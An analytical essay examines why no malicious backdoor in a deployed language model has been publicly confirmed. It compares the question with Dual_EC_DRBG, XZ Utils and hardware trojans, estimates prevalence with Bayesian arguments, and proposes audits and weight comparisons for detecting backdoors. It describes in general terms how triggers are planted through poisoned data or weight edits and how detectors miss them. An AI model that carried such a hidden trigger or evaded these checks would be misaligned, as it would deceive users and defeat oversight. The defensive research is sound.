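These answers are a good reason to be wary of any survey that reports only how many organisations have had an "AI security incident". In this survey, 17.3% of respondents reported a circumvention, but only 3.6% described something the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Companies that sell security for AI have an interest in quoting figures like the first, and their surveys need the same check on what each respondent meant.

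### Researchers who want to publish

Outside researchers have strong reasons to announce a real backdoor attack. The first confirmed case would make its discoverer well known, and a security company could use it to win customers for years. The companies and individuals who found malicious models on Hugging Face in November published within days, although those attacks were much less novel. CrowdStrike published its findings on DeepSeek-R1 without knowing what caused the model's behaviour.

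Keeping a backdoor in a public model secret would require everyone who found it to stay silent. Even if each person who found it independently had an 80% chance of saying nothing, which is surely too high for security researchers, the chance that all of them kept quiet would fall from 80% with one finder to about 11% (0.8¹⁰) with ten. Concealment is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of cases involving popular open-weight models. If such models contain malicious backdoors, it is much more likely that nobody has found them or that nobody can prove who planted them and why.

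Researchers sometimes delay disclosure, as the Lazarus team did while it warned other companies and built defences. Someone who found a malicious backdoor in a widely used model might also give the model's developer time to warn users. Such a delay could explain a gap of several months, but not the lack of any publicly documented case since 2017.

Researchers can also be less free to disclose a backdoor when a client pays for the investigation. A security company that found one in a bank's private model would normally need permission to name the bank. It could publish an account without naming the bank, as security companies often do with other attacks, and would gain some publicity. But if it could not release the weights or the trigger, nobody else could check the claim, and the case would remain unconfirmed.

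### Private models and government secrets

Concealment is a better explanation for private models, because few people can examine the weights and outside testers usually sign confidentiality agreements. A small group could keep a backdoor secret for a long time, although any member might eventually leave the company and talk.

Intelligence agencies have stronger reasons for secrecy. An agency that learned of a backdoor by spying on the attacker could lose its source by announcing the discovery. It might also want to see who supplied the trigger, or use the backdoor itself. It could warn the developer privately and ask for secrecy. Governments do sometimes expose foreign hacking to warn possible victims or embarrass a rival, but they choose when to do it and how much evidence to release.

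Intelligence agencies are most likely to be watching the attackers who would value a backdoor most. If a state had planted one in a private model, the few people who knew might all have reasons to keep quiet. That makes a hidden case possible, but it is not evidence that one exists, since the same argument would apply to almost any secret weapon.

The organisers of TrojAI worked for the US intelligence community. If they had known of a classified case, they probably would not have written without qualification that hidden triggers were not being found in the wild. But they may not have been told of one, because agencies share secrets only with people who need them.

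## How long other hidden compromises stayed hidden

Spies and other attackers have secretly tampered with computer systems, and the public learned of some cases only years later. Those cases give some idea of how long a compromise can go unnoticed and what eventually exposes it. The table also includes one unconfirmed suspicion and another that weakened when investigators looked into it.

| Case | Planted | First public suspicion | Confirmed | What settled it |
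|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator | 2004–2006 | August 2007 at the latest | September 2013, in effect | Leaked government documents |
| Juniper's NetScreen network devices | 2012 | December 2015 | December 2015 | The company's audit of its own code |
| XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux | February 2024 | March 2024 | March 2024 | An engineer investigating slow logins |
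| Malicious circuits inside chips | Unknown | Several times, including 2012 and 2018 | No accepted case | Nothing so far |
| Seeds of the US standard elliptic curves | Probably never; the seeds date from 1997–98 | 2013 or earlier | Suspicion weakened in October 2026 | A reconstruction of how the seeds were made |

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the missing proof of intent

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. In the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Niederhagen's *Dual EC* dates the method's first appearance in a draft standard to June 2004. The US standards agency NIST adopted it two years later.

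The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ, then takes its next secret number from sP. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output by trying the few missing digits, and then multiply by d:

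d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that a person who knew a secret number, d, could break the Dual EC random number generator, but they couldn't show that anyone knew it. An investigator who finds a trigger in a model's weights has much the same difficulty. Several companies, including Microsoft, implemented the generator despite the warning, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*.

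The evidence of intent came six years later, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, summarise press reports from September 2013 that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a programme to make systems exploitable, and that Dual_EC_DRBG was one example. NIST then withdrew the method. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the leaks "effectively confirmed" the backdoor, though he also writes there only that the generator "likely" contains one. In October 2026, Cook stated without qualification in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA had inserted the backdoor.

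Some outsiders had understood the weakness all along. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a history of the algorithm's patents, the cryptography company Certicom began trying in early 2005 to patent ways of exploiting and avoiding it. The application, which included examples of exploitation, was useful evidence and became public in July 2006. Certicom did not publicise it, and it got little attention until Tanja Lange described it in a talk more than seven years later, in December 2013.

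### One changed number at Juniper

Juniper Networks used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen devices, which companies rely on to encrypt traffic between offices. In 2012 an unknown intruder changed one of the generator's parameters and left the encryption code almost untouched. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that this change made it possible to decrypt customers' traffic just by listening to it.

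Juniper announced the tampering in December 2015 and, as CIO reported, said an internal code audit had uncovered it. The company gave few details. Outside researchers worked out the rest by reverse-engineering the old and repaired versions of the software.

This is the confirmed case that most resembles a neural backdoor. The intruder changed a number that the software used, the devices kept working normally, and the public didn't learn of the change for about three years. However, the auditors were examining a single parameter with a known purpose and could compare it with an earlier value, whereas individual weights in a language model have no documented purpose.

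### XZ Utils and half a second's delay

XZ Utils is a data compression package that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first contribution in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 23 February 2024, after 28 months of preparation, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would let its owner run commands on other people's servers.

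The backdoor in xz stayed hidden for 34 days. Freund, the engineer who found it, had noticed that remote logins were using a lot of computing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund, who wrote "I am *not* a security researcher", was not looking for a backdoor, and The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent.

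The attacker designed the backdoor to escape inspection. Part of it existed only in the packaged releases, so a volunteer reading the public repository would have missed that part, and the code stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Still, something other than chance might also have exposed it. Red Hat's systems had been showing memory errors since 4 March, and Jia Tan released a corrected version five days later to stop them. If that version had also removed the delay, the backdoor might have reached the main Linux releases.

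A neural backdoor would be unlikely to be discovered through a delay, as the XZ backdoor was. That delay came from extra work the XZ backdoor did whenever the login program started. A model with altered weights does as many multiplications as the original, so it runs at the same speed. The more likely side effect is a slightly lower score on some task.

Once Freund was suspicious, proof came quickly. A colleague extracted the injected code, and others read it. The code was disguised and gave secret access, which left little doubt about its purpose, so nobody had to identify Jia Tan to confirm the attack.

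### Why the known cases are a biased sample

These periods average a few years, but that probably understates how long hidden compromises last. The average includes only compromises that someone found, and those that stay hidden longest are the least likely to be found.

Suppose attackers plant backdoors at a steady rate for ten years, and each backdoor has the same small chance of discovery every year, so that it would stay hidden for 20 years on average. By the end of the ten years, investigators would have found only about a fifth of the backdoors, and those would have stayed hidden for an average of 3.1 years. An analyst who knew only those cases would underestimate the true average of 20 years by a factor of more than six.

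To avoid this, a researcher needs a list of secrets that somebody made before knowing which ones would come out. Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained something close to that for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their study for the think tank RAND. A private group they call BUSBY gave them information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the public did not know about the flaws these exploits used when BUSBY acquired them.

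Ablon and Bogart could analyse the lifetimes of 127 exploits. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical research. An exploit that had been secret for four years when the study ended counts as having lasted at least four years, just as a patient still alive at the end of a trial counts as having survived at least until then.

| Measure | Time from private discovery to public knowledge |
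|---|---|
| A quarter have become public | 1.51 years |
| Half have become public | 5.07 years |
| Three-quarters have become public | 9.53 years |
| Average | 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84) |

These times begin when BUSBY's researchers found a flaw, so the flaws were older. Ablon and Bogart also estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws in a year. That is well below the rate implied by the average lifetime of 6.9 years, which is about 13.5% a year under the model they used (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). The lower figure is the median of the yearly results, and its calculation includes exploits that the survival analysis left out, which probably explains much of the gap.

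The data have other weaknesses. They come from one group, and BUSBY held back an estimated 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. If those were still secret, leaving them out makes lifetimes look shorter than they were. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection is small and may be unusual. It also notes that the study measures when flaws became public rather than how often a rival agency found them in secret. The flaws were also mostly programmers' mistakes, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can try to make it hard to find.

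The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that most exploits stop working because of routine changes to the software. None of them believed that a customer had exposed a flaw by using it. BUSBY's records only partly support the first belief. In those records, 69 of the flaws received a security patch after someone else found them, and 21 disappeared when programmers revised the code for other reasons.

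Similarly, developers could easily retire a backdoored model before anyone suspected the backdoor, because they replace their models often. People's copies of an open-weight model would preserve the evidence, but few investigators would spend time on a model that hardly anyone still used.

### Malicious circuits in chips

Hardware trojans are probably the closest parallel to neural backdoors. A hardware trojan is a change to a chip's circuits that does nothing until a rare input activates it, and ordinary tests are very unlikely to include that input. Many companies send their chip designs to outside factories, just as the customer in *BadNets* outsourced the training of a model.

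Researchers have built many of these trojans. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan made a working processor with a tiny added circuit that stored a little charge each time a chosen signal changed. When a program made the signal change enough times in quick succession, the circuit gave that program full control of the processor. Detection has advanced too. In 2023 a German team photographed opened chips with an electron microscope, compared the pictures with design files, and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences. Having trustworthy design files made the search far easier, as having a trustworthy original does with model weights.

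Public allegations of hardware backdoors in real use have not been generally accepted. In 2012 two British researchers reported a backdoor in a chip sold for military use. The manufacturer denied having designed one, and other specialists thought the feature was probably a leftover debugging tool. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three named companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but it did not produce a tampered board for others to examine.

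Papers on hardware trojans have commonly acknowledged that no case has been confirmed in a chip that customers relied on. Spies have tampered with finished equipment. In 1984, American investigators used X-rays to find Soviet listening devices in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, where some had been since 1976. But an added device is much easier to see than a few altered transistors among billions.

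Roughly two decades of research on malicious circuits have therefore not settled whether they are rare or just unnoticed, and the same uncertainty could persist for neural backdoors. However, altering a chip requires access to its design or to a factory, and manufacturing is expensive, while backdooring a small open-weight model can cost less than $30, so high cost explains the lack of confirmed cases better for chips than for models. Chips are also harder to inspect, because the German method destroys the chip it examines. Thousands of people can test copies of the same open weights without damaging anything, so a long period without confirmed cases could become evidence that backdoors are rare sooner for models than for chips, provided that people test the models.

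### A suspicion that weakened

Suspicions can also last for years without a backdoor behind them. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet's encryption now uses. Each curve came from a seed, an arbitrary number that a standard procedure scrambles to produce the curve's parameters. The scrambling should prevent a designer from choosing a weak curve directly, but a designer who secretly knew of a rare weakness could try many seeds until one produced a curve that had it. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and the revelations about Dual_EC_DRBG gave people good reason to ask about it.

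The best available account of how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were made had come from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered making them from a joke about deserving a raise. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the current time. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) independently rewrote the procedure and reproduced the published seeds, using start times between May 1997 and April 1998.

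The answer sharply limits how many curves the NSA could have chosen from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allows for any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting second, which gives about a billion choices, or 30 bits. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a hypothetical attack that would have needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many choices. The procedure also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why. Valsorda's calculation already allows for the NSA having picked among them.

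In 2014 a cautious observer could reasonably have suspected both the random number generator and the curves, because the same agency had supplied both without fully explaining either. Only the suspicion about the generator held up. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for politically sensitive groups likewise looks suspicious partly because outsiders lack the records that could explain it.

The investigators could solve the mystery because the procedure was short and gave the same result every time. Repeating a large model's training is far more expensive, and small differences in hardware or software can change the resulting weights. Even an approximate check would require the developer to preserve the data, the settings and the starting random numbers.

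### What carries over to model weights

Readable code helped investigators a great deal in the XZ and Juniper cases, but mainly after somebody had become suspicious, and it may do less to start an investigation. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in life expectancy between flaws in open-source programs (6.5 years) and flaws in closed ones (6.9 years). Their sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from open code, but publishing the code evidently did not lead outsiders to find most flaws quickly. Publishing a model's unreadable weights is even less likely to do so.

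The larger difference is therefore in confirming a suspicion. An engineer who suspects a program can trace its instructions to the hidden access, but can't do the same with a model's weights. A neural backdoor could remain an unproven suspicion for years, as Dual_EC_DRBG did, even if someone noticed its effects as quickly as Freund noticed the slow logins.

Evidence from the attacker's side can reveal a neural backdoor as well as it reveals other hidden compromises. The Snowden documents would have been just as revealing if they had described a plan to poison a model, because a reader needs no technical skill to understand a plan. Investigators might also learn from such a leak which trigger to test. But Green's article warns that "You don't get a Snowden every day," and investigators can't control when a leak happens.

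## How much the silence proves, and what evidence would settle it

Without such a leak, any estimate of how common neural backdoors are has to start from the absence of confirmed public cases. This absence proves a lot if dozens of cases should have become public by now, but very little if the expected number is below one.

### How likely an empty record is

Suppose attackers have tried N times to backdoor a model. An attempt becomes a public case only if the backdoor survives until real users rely on the model, someone finds it, investigators show that it was deliberate and malicious, and someone publishes the evidence. Multiplying the chances of these four steps gives q, the chance that a single attempt becomes a public case. The expected number of public cases is Nq, and

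P(no public case) = (1 − q)^N ≈ exp(−Nq)

The approximation is good when q is small. If Nq is 1, the record has about a 37% chance of being empty. If Nq is 3, the chance is about 5%.

Very different situations can have the same Nq, as two invented examples show.

| | Few attempts, good detection | Many attempts, poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 4 | 400 |
| Chance of being planted and surviving | 50% | 50% |
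| Chance of being found | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of being shown deliberate | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of being published | 80% | 80% |
| Combined chance (q) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected public cases (Nq) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no public case | 67% | 67% |
| Backdoored models that reached users | 2 | 200 |

In both examples the public has probably heard of nothing, although the second has a hundred times as many backdoored models in use.

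The absence of public cases limits the number of attempts, N, but the limit depends on q, the chance that each attempt becomes public. If Nq were above 3, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no public cases, so with 95% confidence N is below 3/q. That means fewer than 30 attempts if q is 10%, but fewer than 3,000 if q is 0.1%.

The formula assumes that each attempt becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others. A criminal who uploads the same backdoored model under 50 names has in effect made one attempt, because an investigator who finds one copy will probably find the others. Attempts also differ in how easy they are to discover. Suppose criminals made ten attempts with a 20% chance each of becoming public, and states made 100 with a 0.1% chance each. The expected number of public cases would be 2.1, and criminals would account for 2 of them. The lack of public cases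 is therefore mostly evidence about the attackers who are easiest to catch.

Recent attempts have had little time to become public. If backdoors became public at the average rate of the secret exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, one planted a year ago would have about a 13% chance of being public by now.

### What the silence does to the rival explanations

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. To compare two explanations, multiply the odds between them before seeing the evidence by the ratio of how probable each makes that evidence:

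odds after = odds before × P(silence | few attempts) / P(silence | many attempts)

For the two examples above, the ratio is 0.67/0.67, or 1. Someone who thought them equally likely before checking the public record should still think so afterwards. If investigators found 2% of the backdoors in the second example instead of 1%, its chance of silence would fall to 45% and the ratio would be about 1.5. The chance that the few-attempts example is true would then rise only from 50% to 60%.

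A fuller comparison also includes few attempts with poor detection and many attempts with good detection. In the next table, each of the four combinations starts with a 25% probability.

| Attempts | Chance that an attempt becomes public | Chance of no public case | Belief after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 67% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 42.6% |
| 400 | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
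| 400 | 0.1% | 67% | 28.7% |

The silence rules out the combination of many attempts and good detection. This raises the probability that attempts are few from 50% to 71%, but it also raises the probability that detection is poor.

Evidence other than the silence then matters a great deal. Few people examine model weights, and it is difficult to trace a strange output to them, so detection is probably poor, whatever the public record contains. Someone who accepts this can drop the two rows with a 10% chance. The chance that there have been few attempts is then 60%, compared with 50% before considering the silence. If detection were known to be good, the same silence would make it almost certain that there had been few attempts.

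These percentages depend on the invented inputs. With 40,000 attempts instead of 400, we would expect about 40 public cases even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of becoming public, so the absence of any is strong evidence against backdooring on that scale. But it doesn't show whether there have been a handful of attempts or a few hundred.

### What a search that finds nothing can prove

Examining models is more informative than waiting for cases to surface, because the examiner knows how many models were checked. Let π be the share of models that contain a malicious backdoor and s the detector's detection rate. If an examiner checks n randomly chosen models, the chance of finding no backdoor is about exp(−nsπ). This falls to 5% when nsπ is about 3. An examiner who finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that

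π < 3/(ns)

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a perfect detector, finding nothing in 3,000 models would mean that fewer than one model in 1,000 had a backdoor. With a detector that catches half of all backdoors, the limit would be one in 500.

A very large scan proves almost nothing if s is close to zero. Düzgün's scan covered 3,273,389 repositories but did not look for backdoors in the weights. Suppose it would catch one backdoored model in a million by luck. Then 3/(ns) is 0.92, so the scan could not rule out that nine in ten models were backdoored, even though that is obviously false.

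Hugging Face's routine checks have the same limitation. Fogel and colleagues list four: a search for known malware, a check for files that run code when loaded, an analysis of model formats by the company Protect AI, and a scan for vulnerable binary code by JFrog. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 of them. These checks help protect users from malicious files, but despite covering a very large number of models (n), they have almost no ability to detect neural backdoors (s).

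A survey estimating how much of everyday AI use involves a backdoored model should also choose models in proportion to their use. Most repositories have few users, so a random sample of them could easily miss the few widely used models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper on Microsoft's trigger scanner, points out that compromising one such model can affect many people downstream.

### The false-alarm problem

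A detector that can examine weights may still flag many more clean models than backdoored ones, because clean models are so much more common. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Düzgün's scan included 226,310 repositories in GGUF, the format people usually use to share language models for their own computers. Suppose that one in 10,000 of these contains a Lazarus-style backdoor, and that the detector built by Zeng and colleagues is run on all of them with the same 91.4% detection rate and 9.7% false-positive rate as in their test.

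| | Repositories | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 23 | 91.4% | 21 |
| Clean | 226,287 | 9.7% | 21,950 |

About 21 of some 22,000 alarms would be genuine, or roughly one in 1,050. The prevalence figure is invented, and the detector might do worse on GGUF files, which often store weights less precisely than the original model. But if backdoors are rare, most alarms from any detector with a similar false-positive rate would be false.

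For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 11,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, by the rule of three. The test of Microsoft's trigger scanner included 13 clean models, according to AI News.

A slower second check would leave few enough models for specialists to investigate by hand. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two AI auditors in the Lazarus experiments, flagged 72.8% of edited checkpoints and 0.97% of clean ones. If it audited all 22,000 flagged models and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 228 would remain, of which 15 would be genuine alarms and 213 false ones. Each audit would take up to two hours, so the second check would take up to about 44,000 hours, or roughly two days with 1,000 audits running at once.

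The two detectors' mistakes are probably related, though, because an unusual neuron in a clean model could mislead both. The 0.97% also comes from a single false alarm among 103 models, so the true rate could be several times higher.

Other detectors for altered weights have similar trouble with clean models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. The scanner labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". A platform could use the "backdoored" label to decide which models to investigate first, but could not use the scanner to approve a model.

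False-positive rates can also rise when a detector is used on models trained in different ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both errors, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. A public platform contains models from thousands of people who chose their own training settings, so anyone testing those models should expect more false positives of this kind.

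### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations for the lack of public cases all predict silence, but they differ in what a thorough search would find.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attacks achieve the same ends | Few planted triggers in either data or weights, then more weight tampering once platforms block malicious templates and scripts | Many backdoors in weights while templates are still easy to abuse |
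| Planted backdoors fail or wear off | Planted triggers in training data that do nothing in the finished models | Backdoors that still work after customers' fine-tuning |
| Nobody finds them | Working malicious backdoors in models that people considered clean | Nothing found in a large search with a known, high detection rate |
| Too little time has passed | Backdoors mostly in recent models, and a growing number of public cases even without better detectors | Several more quiet years while people examine many models |
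| Nobody can prove intent | Investigators' files full of reproducible triggers with no established origin | Investigators finding very few unexplained triggers, or tracing most to ordinary training |
| Those who know keep quiet | Confirmed cases in confidential reports, court records or classified files | Independent access to such records that reveals no cases |

Different explanations could be right for different attackers, so a result for models on a public platform would not settle the question for a developer's private models.

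### Random audits with secretly planted test cases

An audit could measure its own detection rate. The organisers would mix randomly chosen real models with some they had backdoored themselves, and the auditors would examine all of them without knowing which were which. If the auditors caught 45 of 50 planted backdoors, the organisers could estimate s at 90%, or at least about 80% allowing for chance.

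A small audit would not distinguish between the two examples at the start of this comparison. If the second example's 200 backdoored models were spread among 3.27 million repositories, a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors who detect 90% of backdoors would need to check about 55,000 models. At two hours per model, that would take 110,000 hours, or less than five days with 1,000 audits running at once.

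If such an audit found no malicious backdoors, the ratio in Bayes' rule would be about 19 to 1 in favour of the example with few attempts. Someone who began at 50% should then be about 95% sure of it. The ratio for the public silence was 1 to 1, so a few days of computing could do far more to distinguish the two examples than nine years without a case.

The result would depend on how closely the planted backdoors resembled real ones. Suppose half of the real attackers used a method that the auditors could not detect and the organisers had not included. The true detection rate would then be 45% instead of 90%, and the upper limit on prevalence would double. The organisers should therefore plant backdoors made by several independent teams, using both poisoned data and direct edits.

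A positive result would show that a model's weights contain a trigger. Investigators would still have to rule out a natural trojan and establish who planted the trigger. But even a few unexplained triggers with payloads such as a download command would make it much harder to argue that attackers don't tamper with weights.

Researchers have already done much of the preparation needed to settle the question. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, though the datasets can't be used to measure how common backdoors are in the models people use. Zeng and colleagues came closer to measuring this by auditing public checkpoints as well as edited ones, but they did not choose the public ones at random.

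### Comparison with the declared base model

A comparison with the original weights can reveal a very small edit. Tanveer changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%) in five and a half minutes. The edited model then produced a short marker when the trigger appeared. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word matched the original model's at every position tested, so a behavioural check on those prompts would have missed the edit. But when Tanveer compared the edited weights with the originals, one difference was unusually large.

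Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that reliable detection requires this comparison. The detector that caught 91.4% of edits without an original also had a false-positive rate of 9.7%, which is too high to be reliable when thousands of clean models are involved. Papailiopoulos added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

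A positive result would be a model with a few large changes that compression could not explain, even though its publisher claimed only to have compressed it. If those changes also produced a payload, the publisher's false description would be some evidence of intent. This makes the comparison more useful for confirming a case than most detectors, which can identify a suspicious model but can't show that anyone lied about it.

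If a large comparison found nothing, small edits to copies of official models would probably be rare. The comparison would not detect tampering in the originals, and it would be weak evidence about openly fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning study above suggests that examiners can sometimes detect backdoors in fine-tuned models too, but its margin between backdoored and clean models was smaller for other model families, and its threshold for one of them, Qwen, was based on a single clean model.

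The calculation is simple, but the files are large. Faisal puts the GGUF repositories at 2.56 petabytes, which would take about 24 days to download at ten gigabits per second. Examiners would also need to identify the right base model and compress it the same way before comparing the two. Some publishers don't name the base model, and an attacker could name the wrong one. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, does not solve this. As Tanveer notes, if an attacker supplies the checksum along with the model, a match shows only that the customer received the attacker's file intact.

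Microsoft now recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Companies that follow this advice will already be running part of the test. Their results would be more useful for estimating prevalence if they published how many models they compared as well as any suspicious changes they found.

### Rescans of archived checkpoints

Old checkpoints have an advantage over new ones because whoever tampered with a model in 2024 could not have designed the backdoor to evade a detector published in 2026. Examiners could run each new detector on the same archive, as laboratories retest stored blood samples when a better test becomes available.

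Finding malicious backdoors in models that had been public for years would be strong evidence that poor detection accounts for much of the silence, and the models' dates would show how long backdoors stay hidden. Finding them only in recent models would mean that attackers had probably just started. Finding none from any period would count against hidden backdoors of the kinds the detectors could recognise. A null result from the Lazarus detector alone would add little evidence about 2024, because that detector looks for traces of a technique whose core idea dates from February 2026.

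An attacker has good reason to delete a backdoored model once it has served its purpose, and many archives would not contain the deleted model. Platforms could keep withdrawn checkpoints for investigators, and the main cost of doing so is storage.

Developers could also replay stored prompts through an old checkpoint to see whether anyone had ever supplied a trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor they could use, which learns what a fine-tuned model does on ordinary requests and flags unusual ones. It flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with a false-positive rate below 1% on a standard set of exam questions. A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 false alarms in a million prompts, and the developer would need permission to use private conversations. But a match could reveal both the trigger and the payload.

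A rescan could start small, by looking for working triggers in the few public checkpoints that the Lazarus auditors flagged.

### Searches of training data

Only a search of the training data can show that attackers tried and failed. If investigators found hundreds of documents that linked the same odd phrase to the same command, they could try the phrase on models trained on those documents. Any model that responded with the command would contain a backdoor. If a model didn't, filtering or later training would probably have defeated the attempt.

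Random sampling would not be enough to find poisoned documents. If a collection of a billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, as in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, a reviewer who read a million at random would find an average of 0.25 poisoned documents. Even a reviewer who recognised every poisoned document would have to read 12 million for a 95% chance of seeing one. A program that searches the whole collection for repeated phrases would work better, although it would also find a very large number of advertisements, legal notices and quotations.

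A null result would be evidence against crude poisoning, where the documents share a fixed trigger and payload. It would be much weaker evidence against topic-based triggers, or against "inductive" backdoors, whose training data contains neither the trigger nor the payload. It would have no bearing on whether attackers had edited the weights directly.

Even real poisoned documents might have been posted innocently. Researchers post examples of poisoned text, and people publish jailbreaks for fun, so investigators would need to know who posted the documents and whether they hid what they were doing. Copies spread across many websites under false names would be more suspicious than one openly signed page.

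Developers already search their training data for duplicates and spam, so adding a search for possible triggers should take much less work than building a search from scratch. Outsiders can search the collections that developers publish, but most leading developers keep theirs private. A company could let an independent team run the search on the company's computers and publish only the number of documents searched and the types of trigger found.

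### Confidential reporting

Companies might report backdoors to a trusted body that published only totals. One confirmed case in those totals would show that concealment explains at least part of the silence. It would not meet the standard for a publicly confirmed case, because outsiders could not check the evidence.

Zero reports would mean little by themselves, because companies that never look for backdoors will have none to report. The body would also need to collect how many models each company had examined and what share of backdoors its methods detect. Suppose 50 companies each examined 100 models with a detector that caught half of all backdoors, and none found one. If their models were reasonably representative, the rule of three would put the prevalence below 3/(5,000 × 0.5), or about one in 830, which no single company could show with its own 100 models.

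A reporting system would be inexpensive to run compared with auditing the models. It would be harder to persuade companies that a report would not lead to a lawsuit or leak to competitors. Anonymous reporting would help, but it would make it difficult to check whether two reports described the same attack.

The EU and California already receive some incident reports in confidence, but their rules mostly cover harm that has occurred. They could ask developers to also report backdoors discovered before they cause harm, and the number of searches that found nothing. Until they do, even a regulator with access to every report will have incomplete information about how often developers look for backdoors and how often they find them.

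### Court and intelligence disclosures

A court can order a company to produce messages, access logs and training records that outside investigators often lack. In a case about a backdoor, these records could show who changed the weights and why. One convincing set would be enough to confirm that an attack has happened, but it would not show how common attacks are.

The lack of a court case over a backdoor attack is weak evidence that none has happened, because somebody has to suspect a backdoor before suing over it, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many disputes end in private settlements. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may reveal internal records of how a developer handles incidents, but it concerns what agents did during a test, and nobody has suggested that a backdoor was responsible.

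A government that announced a case would also need to publish evidence, such as the trigger and the affected checkpoint, so that others could reproduce the behaviour. It might lose an intelligence source by doing so.

A government could also announce that it had found no attacks. To judge how much that proved, readers would need to know how many models its specialists had examined, how they had chosen them, and how many planted test cases they had caught.
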